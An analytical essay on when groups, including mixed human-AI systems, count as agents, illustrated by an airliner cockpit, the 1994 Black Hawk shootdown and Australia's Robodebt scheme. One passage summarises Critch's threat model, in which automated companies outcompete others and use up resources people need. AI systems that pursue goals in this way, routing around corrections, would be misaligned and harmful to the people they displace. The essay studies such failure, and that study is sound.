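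Several features keep this system working toward its purpose. Both pilots want to land safely, and both are on board. The card shows which weight they chose, and the weight display is a few inches above it, so either pilot can check the choice at any time. The speeds are on the card, on two dials and probably in two memories, so an error in one place will conflict with the others. A pilot who lets the speed drift hears about it almost at once. A rater who ranks chatbot replies has none of these safeguards and never finds out how a user's presentation went. Highly trained military crews can also fail without them, as they did when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

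Not all of these safeguards were planned. Extending the flaps tends to tip the nose up or down, and Hutchins thinks airlines probably had one pilot call for the flaps and the other move the handle so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls. This also means a second person checks every change. So a mixed system can have good as well as bad properties that no member intended.

The redundancy is limited because every copy of the speeds comes from the same card. If the monitoring pilot picks the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, and only a comparison with the weight display will reveal the error. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but acknowledges that crews sometimes miss such items, occasionally with fatal results. The account is also stylised, built mainly from procedures rather than records of particular flights, so it is a better guide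 to how the cockpit catches errors than to how often it does.

The cockpit adapts to some changes in the consequences of its actions. The crew use a different card for a heavier aircraft, and when a change in the wind alters the airspeed, they call it out and correct it. But if damage to a wing raised its stall speed, the card would still give 128 knots for landing, and every cross-check would confirm that speed. The cockpit would adapt only if a pilot noticed the damage and chose a higher speed. The card and the bugs keep the crew to a plan that the pilots can depart from when necessary. In normal flight, the crew usually correct one part, such as a misplaced bug, but they find the fault because of how the whole system works.

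### Three criteria for a hybrid agent

Hutchins claims that the cockpit has a memory, but he does not claim that it is an agent. The pilots already want to land safely, and nothing in the approach requires a further agent with the same goal. The case for such an agent may be stronger where machines do more of the thinking. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that people and AI can form an agent together if they meet three criteria.

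Goal alignment means all the parts work towards the same goals. The AI's designers must be able to specify these goals and make sure it reliably follows them, but the AI does not have to understand them as a colleague would. Functional complementarity means people and machines contribute different abilities and achieve something neither could alone. For example, a diagnostic system can search thousands of scans for signs of disease, while a doctor decides on treatment based on the patient's circumstances. Stable interactivity means the parts keep working together reliably and recalibrate as conditions change. Here the paper cites Hutchins's cockpit as a place where people come to trust one another through roles and standard forms of communication.

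The paper's main opponents think a group acts as one only if its members share certain conscious intentions, so an AI without consciousness would disqualify any group it joined. The paper calls it a category mistake to judge the whole by the inner properties of its parts. It also distinguishes hybrid agents from organisms. A human body is an agent made of cells that are not agents, but the people in a hybrid agent remain agents and can still adjust what the AI does.

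Critics reply that criteria of this kind count too many things as part of a mind, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. The paper describes a scholar who relies on Google and Wikipedia while writing an article. If contributing to the work is enough, the scholar's mind temporarily includes Google's servers, which is absurd. Robert Rupert adds that external stores do not behave like human memory. Old memories interfere with new ones, and people remember best what they came up with themselves, but writing a new line in a notebook does not affect the lines above it.

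In response, *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* distinguishes the parts of a system from the instruments it merely uses. Something counts as a part only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and the system could not do without it. The paper also argues that an AI, unlike a notebook, can change along with its users. For example, a radiologist learns when to trust a program that detects tumours, and the program improves with the radiologist's feedback. The paper uses the same example to answer critics who say that people can only use an AI as a tool because it cannot understand them. It argues that reliable mutual adjustment is enough for joint agency, even without a shared inner life.

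This reply excludes Google, but it also seems to exclude speed bugs. Hutchins describes how pilots could manage without them by remembering the numbers and reading the bare scale, and a bug learns nothing from the pilot who moves it. A test that excludes the best-documented memory outside anyone's head is probably too strict, or else it tests for something other than what Hutchins found. Parts can also be more or less indispensable, and the paper lists how to measure such deep integration among its unsolved problems.

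Goal alignment is an odd requirement for agency in any case. The paper requires the AI's objectives to fit human values, which would rule out a pipeline that steadily pursued something none of its members wanted, however cleverly it got round obstacles, even though people most need to recognise that kind of pipeline.

The paper's example of a hiring committee supports this. The committee uses an AI that learned from biased records and rates applicants from certain groups too low. The members come to trust it and stop checking its ratings, so the committee discriminates more than they would have on their own. The paper recommends redesigning how the people and the AI work together instead of just debugging the AI. That is sensible advice whether or not the committee is an agent, and the example shows that close integration can make a result worse.

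### The left-handed employees

Whether a group is an agent also affects whom people can blame. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, starts from Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame may be small compared with the harm. Like the realists about courts and firms, Storrs-Fox believes that some groups are agents, and holds the British state fully culpable. Storrs-Fox expects such groups will soon include AI agents working as engineers, managers or safety inspectors.

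Storrs-Fox uses an example to argue that the human staff of a mixed company may not be a group agent we can blame. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because they coordinate only as part of the whole company and have no goals or actions of their own. If the company replaced every right-handed employee with an AI agent, the left-handed employees would become its entire human staff, but it is hard to see how that would turn them into a group agent. The mixed company may then be the only group agent to blame.

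The example is persuasive about the human staff, but it does not prove that the company is still an agent after the replacement. Storrs-Fox can assume this only because the company was an agent before. A training pipeline assembled from contractors, models and filters has no such history. Raters who never speak to each other are a lot like the left-handed employees, but there may be no larger agent for them to belong to. The two pilots differ because they coordinate directly and might form a group agent on their own, without the instruments.

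Storrs-Fox thinks a mixed group can often escape blame even when it is an agent. People do not hold a dog morally culpable for dirtying a carpet, because dogs cannot understand moral matters, and many philosophers say the same of current AI. A mixed group can understand such matters through its human members, but it is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action. This requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about, not merely to work somewhere in the organisation.

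Storrs-Fox does not say exactly which roles these are. The cockpit would presumably pass, because one person calls for each flap change and another carries it out. A chatbot company might fail for a particular harmful reply if its staff see only average scores. If Storrs-Fox is right, a company could make itself less blameworthy by moving people away from its decisions, so regulators would have a reason to care where those people are.

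### Agents made of agents

These arguments depend heavily on examples, because there is no accepted theory of when parts add up to an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of humans and AIs, calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as corporations made of departments or states made of citizens. For now, Kulveit relies on Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether it is useful to treat both the collective and its members as agents.

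Kulveit wants the theory to describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract does not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and allow the levels to conflict. A corporation might want its employees to be more loyal, or gain agency at their expense. Kulveit compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists, gamblers and moralists each understood part of the subject and few people thought mathematics could unify it. A year later, in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, Hallgren (2025) still saw no foundational theory that predicts when a collection of parts will become an agent. Mixed pipelines complicate the problem because some of their members, such as filters, are not agents.

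A review of Kulveit's post offers a small model of how a group's intent can differ from its members'. The reviewer is probably Vanessa Kosoy, since the review proposes to build on her theories and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* singles her out among that year's reviewers on the forum LessWrong. In the model, a choice shows intent if some combination of goal and beliefs would make it strictly better than every alternative. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss.

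Taken separately, each player can have intent. Suppose Player 1 wants the two results to match but believes that Player 2 will foresee any fixed choice and do the opposite. Choosing heads or tails then gives no chance of a match, while tossing a coin gives a chance of one half, so tossing is strictly best. Tossing is also strictly best for Player 2, who wants the results to differ and believes that Player 1 will copy any fixed choice. The example depends on these beliefs. If Player 1 thought that Player 2's play had nothing to do with Player 1's own choice, the value of tossing would be the average of the values of heads and tails, so tossing could not be better than both.

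Now treat the pair as one agent. It has no opponent to outguess, and tossing both coins makes all four results equally likely. If u is the value the pair places on each result, then:

value of tossing both = [u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)] / 4

This average cannot be higher than the largest of the four values, and the pair could get that value for certain by choosing the outcome that has it. So no goal makes tossing both coins strictly best, and the pair has no intent, although each player does. If both players choose heads instead, the pair does have intent, because a goal that values two heads at 1 and everything else at 0 makes that choice strictly best. Choosing heads twice is then worth 1, compared with 1/2 if one player tosses and the other chooses heads, and 1/4 if both toss.

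The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and it is certainly too broad. Under it, two strangers in different cities who each happen to choose heads also have intent as a pair, because some goal fits what they did. As with the clockwork mouse, ruling them out would require changing something.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make such changes part of the test. They build one causal model of the members and a simpler one in which the group is a single agent, then check whether the simpler model still predicts correctly when someone intervenes on the members. Both models can contain agents, which partly meets Kulveit's demand for the same kind of object at every level. They use this method to prove Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that an actor and its critic can be treated as a single agent.

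They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6 per cent smaller than that of a forecast that nothing would change. It was 95.0 per cent smaller under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9.3 per cent larger than that of the no-change forecast.

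So the same population can behave like an agent under one aggregation rule and not under another. The simulation is only a proof of concept with invented preferences, and some of the failure under random choice may reflect how hard random outcomes are to predict. Still, it measures something that the debate about hybrid agents has mostly settled by intuition.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a system whose members all follow fixed rules can be an agent only in a trivial sense, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the whole acts. A rule is fixed if it stays the same whatever happens to the rules governing the rest of the system. A card, a dial and a set of bugs therefore cannot amount to an agent on their own, and neither can a chain of unchanging scripts. Adding a pilot who would fly differently with a damaged wing removes this obstacle, but it does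 not prove that the cockpit is an agent.

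## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, which no one involved intended

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the fighter pilots were talking to a radar aircraft whose crew knew that the helicopters had flown into the area. The people who needed to share information were in five aircraft and several headquarters, unlike an airliner's two pilots, who sit side by side with the same speed card in front of them.

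The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries began in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Each day, F-15s were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. An AWACS, a radar plane with a team of controllers aboard, watched the zone from Turkish airspace. The Army's Black Hawks carried supplies and took officers to visit Kurdish villages.

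An Air Force board investigated the shootdown within six weeks. Congress later asked its investigators at the General Accounting Office (GAO) to review the board's work, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) corrects the board on several points. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* reconstructs the sequence of events in more detail.

### What each part contributed

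The helicopters entered the zone first. Their crews reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town near the border. Half an hour later they told the AWACS's enroute controller, who handled traffic to and from the zone, that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller did not recognise or look up the code name they used for Irbil, and assumed that the helicopters would stay near the zone's edge.

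Mountains then hid the helicopters from the radar, and the letter H that marked them disappeared from the controllers' screens. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the stray symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. At a court-martial, the senior director explained that commanders on the ground saw the same display, so the crew removed the symbol to avoid sending them an inaccurate picture.

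The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had first entered. Within two minutes, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. The pilot reported it, and a controller replied that the AWACS had no radar contacts there. After a second report, the enroute controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. Yet GAO notes that the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' identification signals in the minutes before the shooting, including two minutes without a break. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

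The fighters could also identify aircraft electronically. An F-15 sends out a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The pilots tried two modes of this system, Mode I and Mode IV. Mode I used one code inside the zone and another outside it, and the helicopters were still using the outside code. The president of the accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s got no Mode I reply. GAO disagreed because an Air Force analysis had found that the equipment should have displayed any Mode I reply, whatever the code, on the settings the pilots described for some of their attempts. (Leveson and colleagues report that this correction concerned Mode IV.) Mode IV showed a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and neither the board nor GAO could establish why.

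The pilots then flew past the helicopters. The lead pilot looked at them for three or four seconds, and the wingman looked for two or three from farther away. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. None of the training photographs of Black Hawks showed these tanks, and the Army had taken the photographs from the ground. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

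One officer on the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, could have stopped the fighter pilots. Written orders required the pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to this officer, but they did not. The officer overheard them but was still considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap, and did not expect the pilots to fire so soon. The pilots had no need to hurry. The operation's mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone.

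The task force's commander blamed the haste partly on rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter kill. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. So the F-15 pilots may have wanted a kill, and they meant to destroy the helicopters. But they believed the helicopters were Iraqi, and nobody in the operation intended to kill the people on board.

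### How practice drifts away from the rules

The best-known explanation is Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2002), which attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

It begins with planners who write rules for the whole operation. They have to allow for occasions when every unit depends on every other, so they specify who enters first, who talks to whom and on which frequency. But on most days the units hardly affect one another. Following all the rules then costs time and brings no visible benefit, so people adjust them to suit their own work. In this operation, the adjustments included the following:

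| Rule for the whole operation | Usual practice | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before anyone else enters | Helicopters flew to Zakhu earlier, under an official exception | They made the trip often and usually stayed near the border |
| Aircraft change radio frequency on entering the zone | Helicopters kept the outside frequency | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios |
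| A separate controller takes over aircraft inside the zone | The enroute controller kept the helicopters | Handing them over twice for a short visit was extra work |
| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element | Pilots may not have done so regularly | That officer could listen to the radio |

Each adjustment worked for the unit that made it, and newcomers learned it as the normal way to do the job. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they also routinely used the outside identification code in the zone and that nobody had corrected them. AWACS crews served for only about 30 days at a time, so instructors joined each new crew's first flight to show them how things were really done. On 14 April, one instructor was on a break in the galley and the other was napping.

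In the last stage, a rare situation makes the units depend on one another. Each has adapted to its own routine but still expects the others to follow the written rules. The F-15 pilots thought the zone was empty because it should have been, and nobody had told them about the exception for helicopters. Their copy of the day's flight orders listed the Black Hawks' flying times only "as required". By then the helicopters had flown far beyond the border, where the usual reasons for treating them differently no longer applied.

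Having many people on the AWACS did not solve the problem. *Friendly Fire* has a section on the "fallacy of social redundancy", the belief that extra people always add safety, when each may leave the job to someone else. When investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the senior director answered, "No one is responsible," according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

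Snook concludes that this was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation, and that the people involved behaved as theory would predict. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. Drift also explains other disasters, such as the launch of the space shuttle Challenger after NASA had grown used to damaged seals.

It explains the helicopters' radio settings better than the fighters' haste. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the Airborne Command Element's instructions to break off an interception. The operation's director of air operations then met with the F-15 representative and restated the rule that this officer's word was final. Several officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots lacked discipline. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had attended the meeting, but officials said that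 the fighter pilots all knew about the incident.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues ask what should have prevented drift from becoming dangerous. They treat safety as a matter of control, roughly as a thermostat controls temperature. A controller needs a limit to enforce, an accurate idea of what is happening, a way to act, and feedback about the results. In an organisation, pilots control aircraft, radar crews control traffic, and commanders control the procedures both follow. An accident happens when controllers at one or more levels fail to enforce the necessary limits, which Leveson and colleagues call safety constraints.

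At the lowest level, the constraint was that nobody should fire on friendly aircraft. To respect it, the pilots had to know who was in the zone. The AWACS crew had to prevent misidentification, and the commanders had to make sure Army and Air Force equipment and procedures worked together.

The radio failure shows why it helps to look at several levels. The helicopter crews' apparent mistake was not changing to the zone's frequency, but they could not have heard the fighters on it anyway, because the F-15s were using an anti-jamming mode that the helicopters' radios could not receive. The flight rules required F-15 pilots to switch this mode off when talking to certain aircraft, but the list omitted Black Hawks. At a higher level, staff had told the task force's commander that keeping the helicopters on the other frequency was a safety measure, but nobody had checked it against the fighters'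 procedures.

The commander also had misleading feedback. As an active F-16 pilot, the commander attended F-16 briefings, saw the helicopters' schedules there and assumed that every squadron received them. But the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. F-15s did not, so their leader had no such reason to ask. The commander had also flown as a passenger in the Black Hawks and afterward believed that the AWACS tracked them well.

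More accurate warnings had no effect. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and asked for radios that could reach the fighters. They got the radios only after the accident. The task force had also abolished the job of coordinating the helicopters with the Air Force without assigning the work to anyone else. The helicopter unit had not sent anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

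Leveson and colleagues accept that practice drifted, but they disagree with Snook about why the two controllers failed to share information about the helicopters. Snook thinks it was because a broken terminal had forced them to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues point out that the enroute controller normally didn't hand the helicopters over to the other controller, even when the two sat side by side. Fixing the terminal might have led to more casual conversation, but it would not have given anyone the job of tracking helicopters inside the zone.

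Their account is more useful for making repairs. People will always adapt rules to their work, and often improve them, so an organisation needs some way to notice when the combined changes have become unsafe. The method's weakness is that analysts who know how an accident ended can find a missing constraint behind almost every event. One Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown, and a list of missing constraints does not show which to correct first.

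### Whether to look for a misaligned agent

Each of the operation's units adapted to the consequences of its own actions, but the operation as a whole did not adapt when the danger to helicopters increased, because the evidence did not change what its commanders did. The operation's behaviour over three years fits the goal of keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the zone. Saying that its goal on 14 April was to destroy slow aircraft it could not identify only redescribes the shooting and would not have helped anyone predict it.

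The shootdown supports the view that a system can go badly wrong without having a goal of its own. An investigator who assumes that such harm must come from a misaligned agent will look for someone who wanted the wrong thing, or perhaps for a hidden purpose in the organisation. If the Air Force had only replaced both pilots with better-motivated ones, the new pilots would have had the same photographs, incomplete schedule and incompatible radios. A new AWACS crew would still have had no clear procedure for helicopters.

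The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director, who was acquitted. The pilots and several others received reprimands, and some later lost their flying or controlling duties for at least three years. But commanders also began changing the system the day after the shootdown. GAO lists the addition of the helicopters' flight times to the daily orders, new radios, white stripes on the rotor blades, and a spoken check that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone. These changes would help even if everyone kept the same goals.

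Individual conduct still mattered. The Air Force's task force attributed the accident to two failures of crew performance, and the wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". A second look might have saved everyone. No one can tell which repair did the most good, because accidents like this were already so rare that the absence of another proves little. The argument against looking for a misaligned agent is that correcting the members' goals would have left most of the causes in place.

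Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, generalises this idea in the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A process is agent-agnostic if its outcome does not depend on which agents carry out the steps, and robust if the outcome tends to stay the same when some details change. In Critch's main example, companies automate more and more of their work because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is much the same when Critch varies which jobs the companies automate first.

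The drift over Iraq was agent-agnostic in this sense. AWACS crews changed every month, but the enroute controller still kept responsibility for the helicopters. The shootdown itself was much less robust, because one timely radio call could have prevented it.

Critch's example also suggests a reason to look for an agent. If one company slows down to protect people, its competitors take its customers and production continues. Closing off one route leads the companies to find another, much as an agent would if it wanted production to grow. An observer who treats the market as pursuing growth may predict the effect of a new rule better than one who studies each company separately. That would meet Dennett's criterion, but the market would still have to pass the adaptation test.

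The reply is right about some processes, but resistance to change is not enough to identify them. Before the shootdown, the task force's commander repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot to join the staff, and a superior refused because few were available. Afterward, the staff got one. The resistance was inertia and ended once the problem seemed serious enough, whereas a process that behaved like an agent would work around such a correction.

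The F-15 pilots' behaviour comes closest to this. After the earlier interception, several of them complained to the Airborne Command Element (ACE) on duty that ACEs were perhaps too cautious. A week later, two F-15 pilots fired without consulting the ACE. Even if those two were deliberately avoiding another refusal, their own wish to engage would explain it without any larger agent. A stronger candidate would be an organisation that keeps pursuing a target when someone blocks its usual method, as may have happened with Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme.

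## Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to claim debts from current and former welfare recipients. Officials relied on tax records and simple arithmetic, which a computer program applied automatically from 2016. The method was unlawful and created many debts that nobody owed. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

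A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later questioned 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) is therefore unusually good evidence about who kept a mixed pipeline running, and how.

### From officers to automatic letters

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. For years, Human Services had compared the income that people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Its officers then picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. Before the department claimed a debt, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply details of the pay.

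Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax record as sufficient evidence unless the person could disprove it. A program compared the tax record with the income the person had reported and told them by letter to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given. If the result was too high for the benefit the person had received, the program recorded a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. The department then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

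The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The expected savings depended on reviewing cases without the officers, who had reviewed 20,000 files a year. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken them 43 years at that rate. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

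### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of a year and claims benefits in the other 13, when they earn nothing. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so this person owes nothing. But if the employer gives the whole year as the period of employment, the program divides the total of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work.

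The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. To keep the numbers simple, imagine a benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. At the averaged income, the person would have been entitled to:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

They received A$500, so the program finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The penalty raises this to A$6,435.

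In this example, the person and the employer both reported the income correctly. If the employer had entered the dates of the 13 working fortnights, the program would have assigned A$2,000 to each of those and nothing to the rest, and there would have been no debt. Employers did not have to be that precise, so whether someone received a bill could depend on how their employer had filled in a form.

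Averaging works for people with steady pay. Before Robodebt, officers had sometimes used it, usually when the person agreed that the result matched what they had earned. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Staff were already making the same error from July 2015, while the online system was still under development, because the manual version of the scheme also relied on averaged tax data when people did not respond. Automation made the error much more common. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those whose cases had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

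### The target and the warnings

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that would save A$1.7 billion over five years. It expected the 866,857 reviews alone to bring in A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 each. In making this estimate, it treated a difference between two records as a sign of a debt and ignored the likelihood that officers had already recovered most of the money by reviewing the 20,000 most promising files each year.

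Officials had evidence against the scheme before it began, and more arrived every year. The Commission's findings, together with the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report*, show what happened to the main warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated by hand | It went on developing the scheme |
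| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services kept averaging in the plan but left it out of the Cabinet proposal |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | A manager told staff that a brief on the results would not go to the department's head |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | The permanent head told staff to stop working on it |
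| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | Human Services neither appealed nor changed its method |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC wrote a critical report | The head of Human Services decided that PwC should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Social Services left the advice in draft |

The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, after newspapers had run many stories about false debts and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", and at first gave the Ombudsman only this advice. When the Ombudsman's staff asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and falsely claimed that Human Services had since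 changed the scheme to meet the objections in it. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised the online system but accepted that its rules reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was legal.

Other warnings failed because officials were not interested in them. The official who ran internal reviews at Human Services admitted to the Commission that she had not read the tribunal's March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

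### Did the scheme pursue savings?

The program itself did not adapt, and would have kept dividing by 26 whatever happened to the people who received its letters. The program and the two departments, taken together, did adapt, and each change removed an obstacle while leaving averaging in place. Officials rewrote the proposal when the lawyers objected. After the public objected, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had staff improve the website and put a person back in the process before each averaged debt. When most people could not or would not use the website, the department hired temporary staff to deal with them.

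This is much closer to an agent's behaviour than anything in the Black Hawk case, where practice drifted without a goal. In 2017, someone could have predicted that the departments would answer each new criticism with the smallest change that saved the scheme, and they would have been right for more than two years.

The human check that Tudge restored made little difference. Officers had previously protected people by looking for better evidence before claiming a debt. The new step still ended in averaging if the recipient did not supply any. Putting a human back restores that protection only if the human can obtain different information and act on it.

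It is less clear that the goal was saving money. That goal fits the events of 2015 and 2016 well. The Commission found that the focus on promised numbers in those years meant stopping "was never an option". But it later became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised, and the temporary staff added to its costs. An agent that wanted to save money should have reconsidered. After early 2017, the departments' behaviour better fits the goal of avoiding admitting that the scheme was unlawful. A target can cause this change because it is a public promise, which officials may keep defending after the money has stopped coming in.

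The departments also did not adapt to some of the scheme's consequences. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme claimed debts from them. Some of these deaths may have led to a review of the individual case, but none led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

### The people who did the adapting

The Commission could often name the person behind a change. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, was central to drafting the Cabinet proposal, which stated that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income. The Commission concluded that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the social services minister, Scott Morrison, wanted the scheme and the savings were impossible without averaging. Morrison had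 signed a document stating that the law would have to change, and the Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the new proposal contradicted it. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman.

Others knew less. Two of the officials who developed the idea thought the law already allowed averaging. The Commission accepted that Wilson did not know in 2015 that Human Services would go ahead with it, but found that she had avoided asking too closely. Most Cabinet ministers could not tell from the proposal that it involved averaging. Some of these gaps in people's knowledge existed because others had created them, which makes Robodebt different from cases in which everyone held one piece of the information and nobody intended the result.

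These findings weaken the case for a separate group agent. List argued for such agents because we sometimes cannot explain events without them, but here people's ambitions and fears explain a great deal. A defender of the group-agent reading can reply that the behaviour stayed the same when the people changed. At least five ministers shared responsibility for the scheme at different times. Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell in September 2017, had played no part in creating it and asked more than once whether it was lawful, yet it continued for another two years.

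The reply is weakened by the fact that important people had stayed. Leon asked the department's chief lawyer, Musolino, whether the scheme was lawful, and she said it was. The Commission found that she had no reasonable basis for saying so, and that honest advice would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017. Campbell had meanwhile moved to run Social Services. Nobody replaced all the senior officials at once, which would have been the surest test of the group-agent reading.

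The Commission did find causes that no single official controlled. Ministers had made clear that they wanted savings and a "crackdown" on cheats, and the pressure spread down through both departments until staff were afraid to deliver bad news. Another manager in Withnell's position might well have acted similarly. Treating the departments as one agent is therefore useful for predicting how they would handle the next warning. But it would also make it easy to overlook the occasions when one person could have ended the scheme by sending a document to the right place.

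The victims' final claim against the government was for misfeasance in public office. This requires a public officer who knows an act is unlawful, or recklessly ignores the possibility, and has a similar attitude to the harm it may cause. Beach thought a trial would have depended mainly on what particular officials were thinking. Once the claimants had proved that, he thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable, because employers are legally responsible for what their employees do at work. A court can therefore make an organisation pay without deciding whether the organisation itself has a mind. The government settled, so no court ruled on what the officials knew.

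Individual blame has been limited. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, finds that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services, and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It clears the other four, including Morrison, as SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because they had made key admissions in a form that criminal courts cannot use.

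### Why correcting single debts did not stop it

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove one. Human Services obeyed each ruling by looking for other evidence of that person's income, but kept averaging everyone else's. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, and an appeal would have made the argument public. By not appealing, the departments avoided bad publicity, according to findings quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Correcting individual cases also satisfied the people who were able to fight the method, while leaving other people's debts in place.

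Human Services tried the same approach when Masterton, whom it had billed, went to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging had no legal basis in the case, and the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, for an opinion. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. The government then settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income data was not enough to prove a debt.

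On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averaging alone. The court case succeeded where the tribunal had failed because the declaration was public and concerned the method, so officials could not comply by correcting one person's account.

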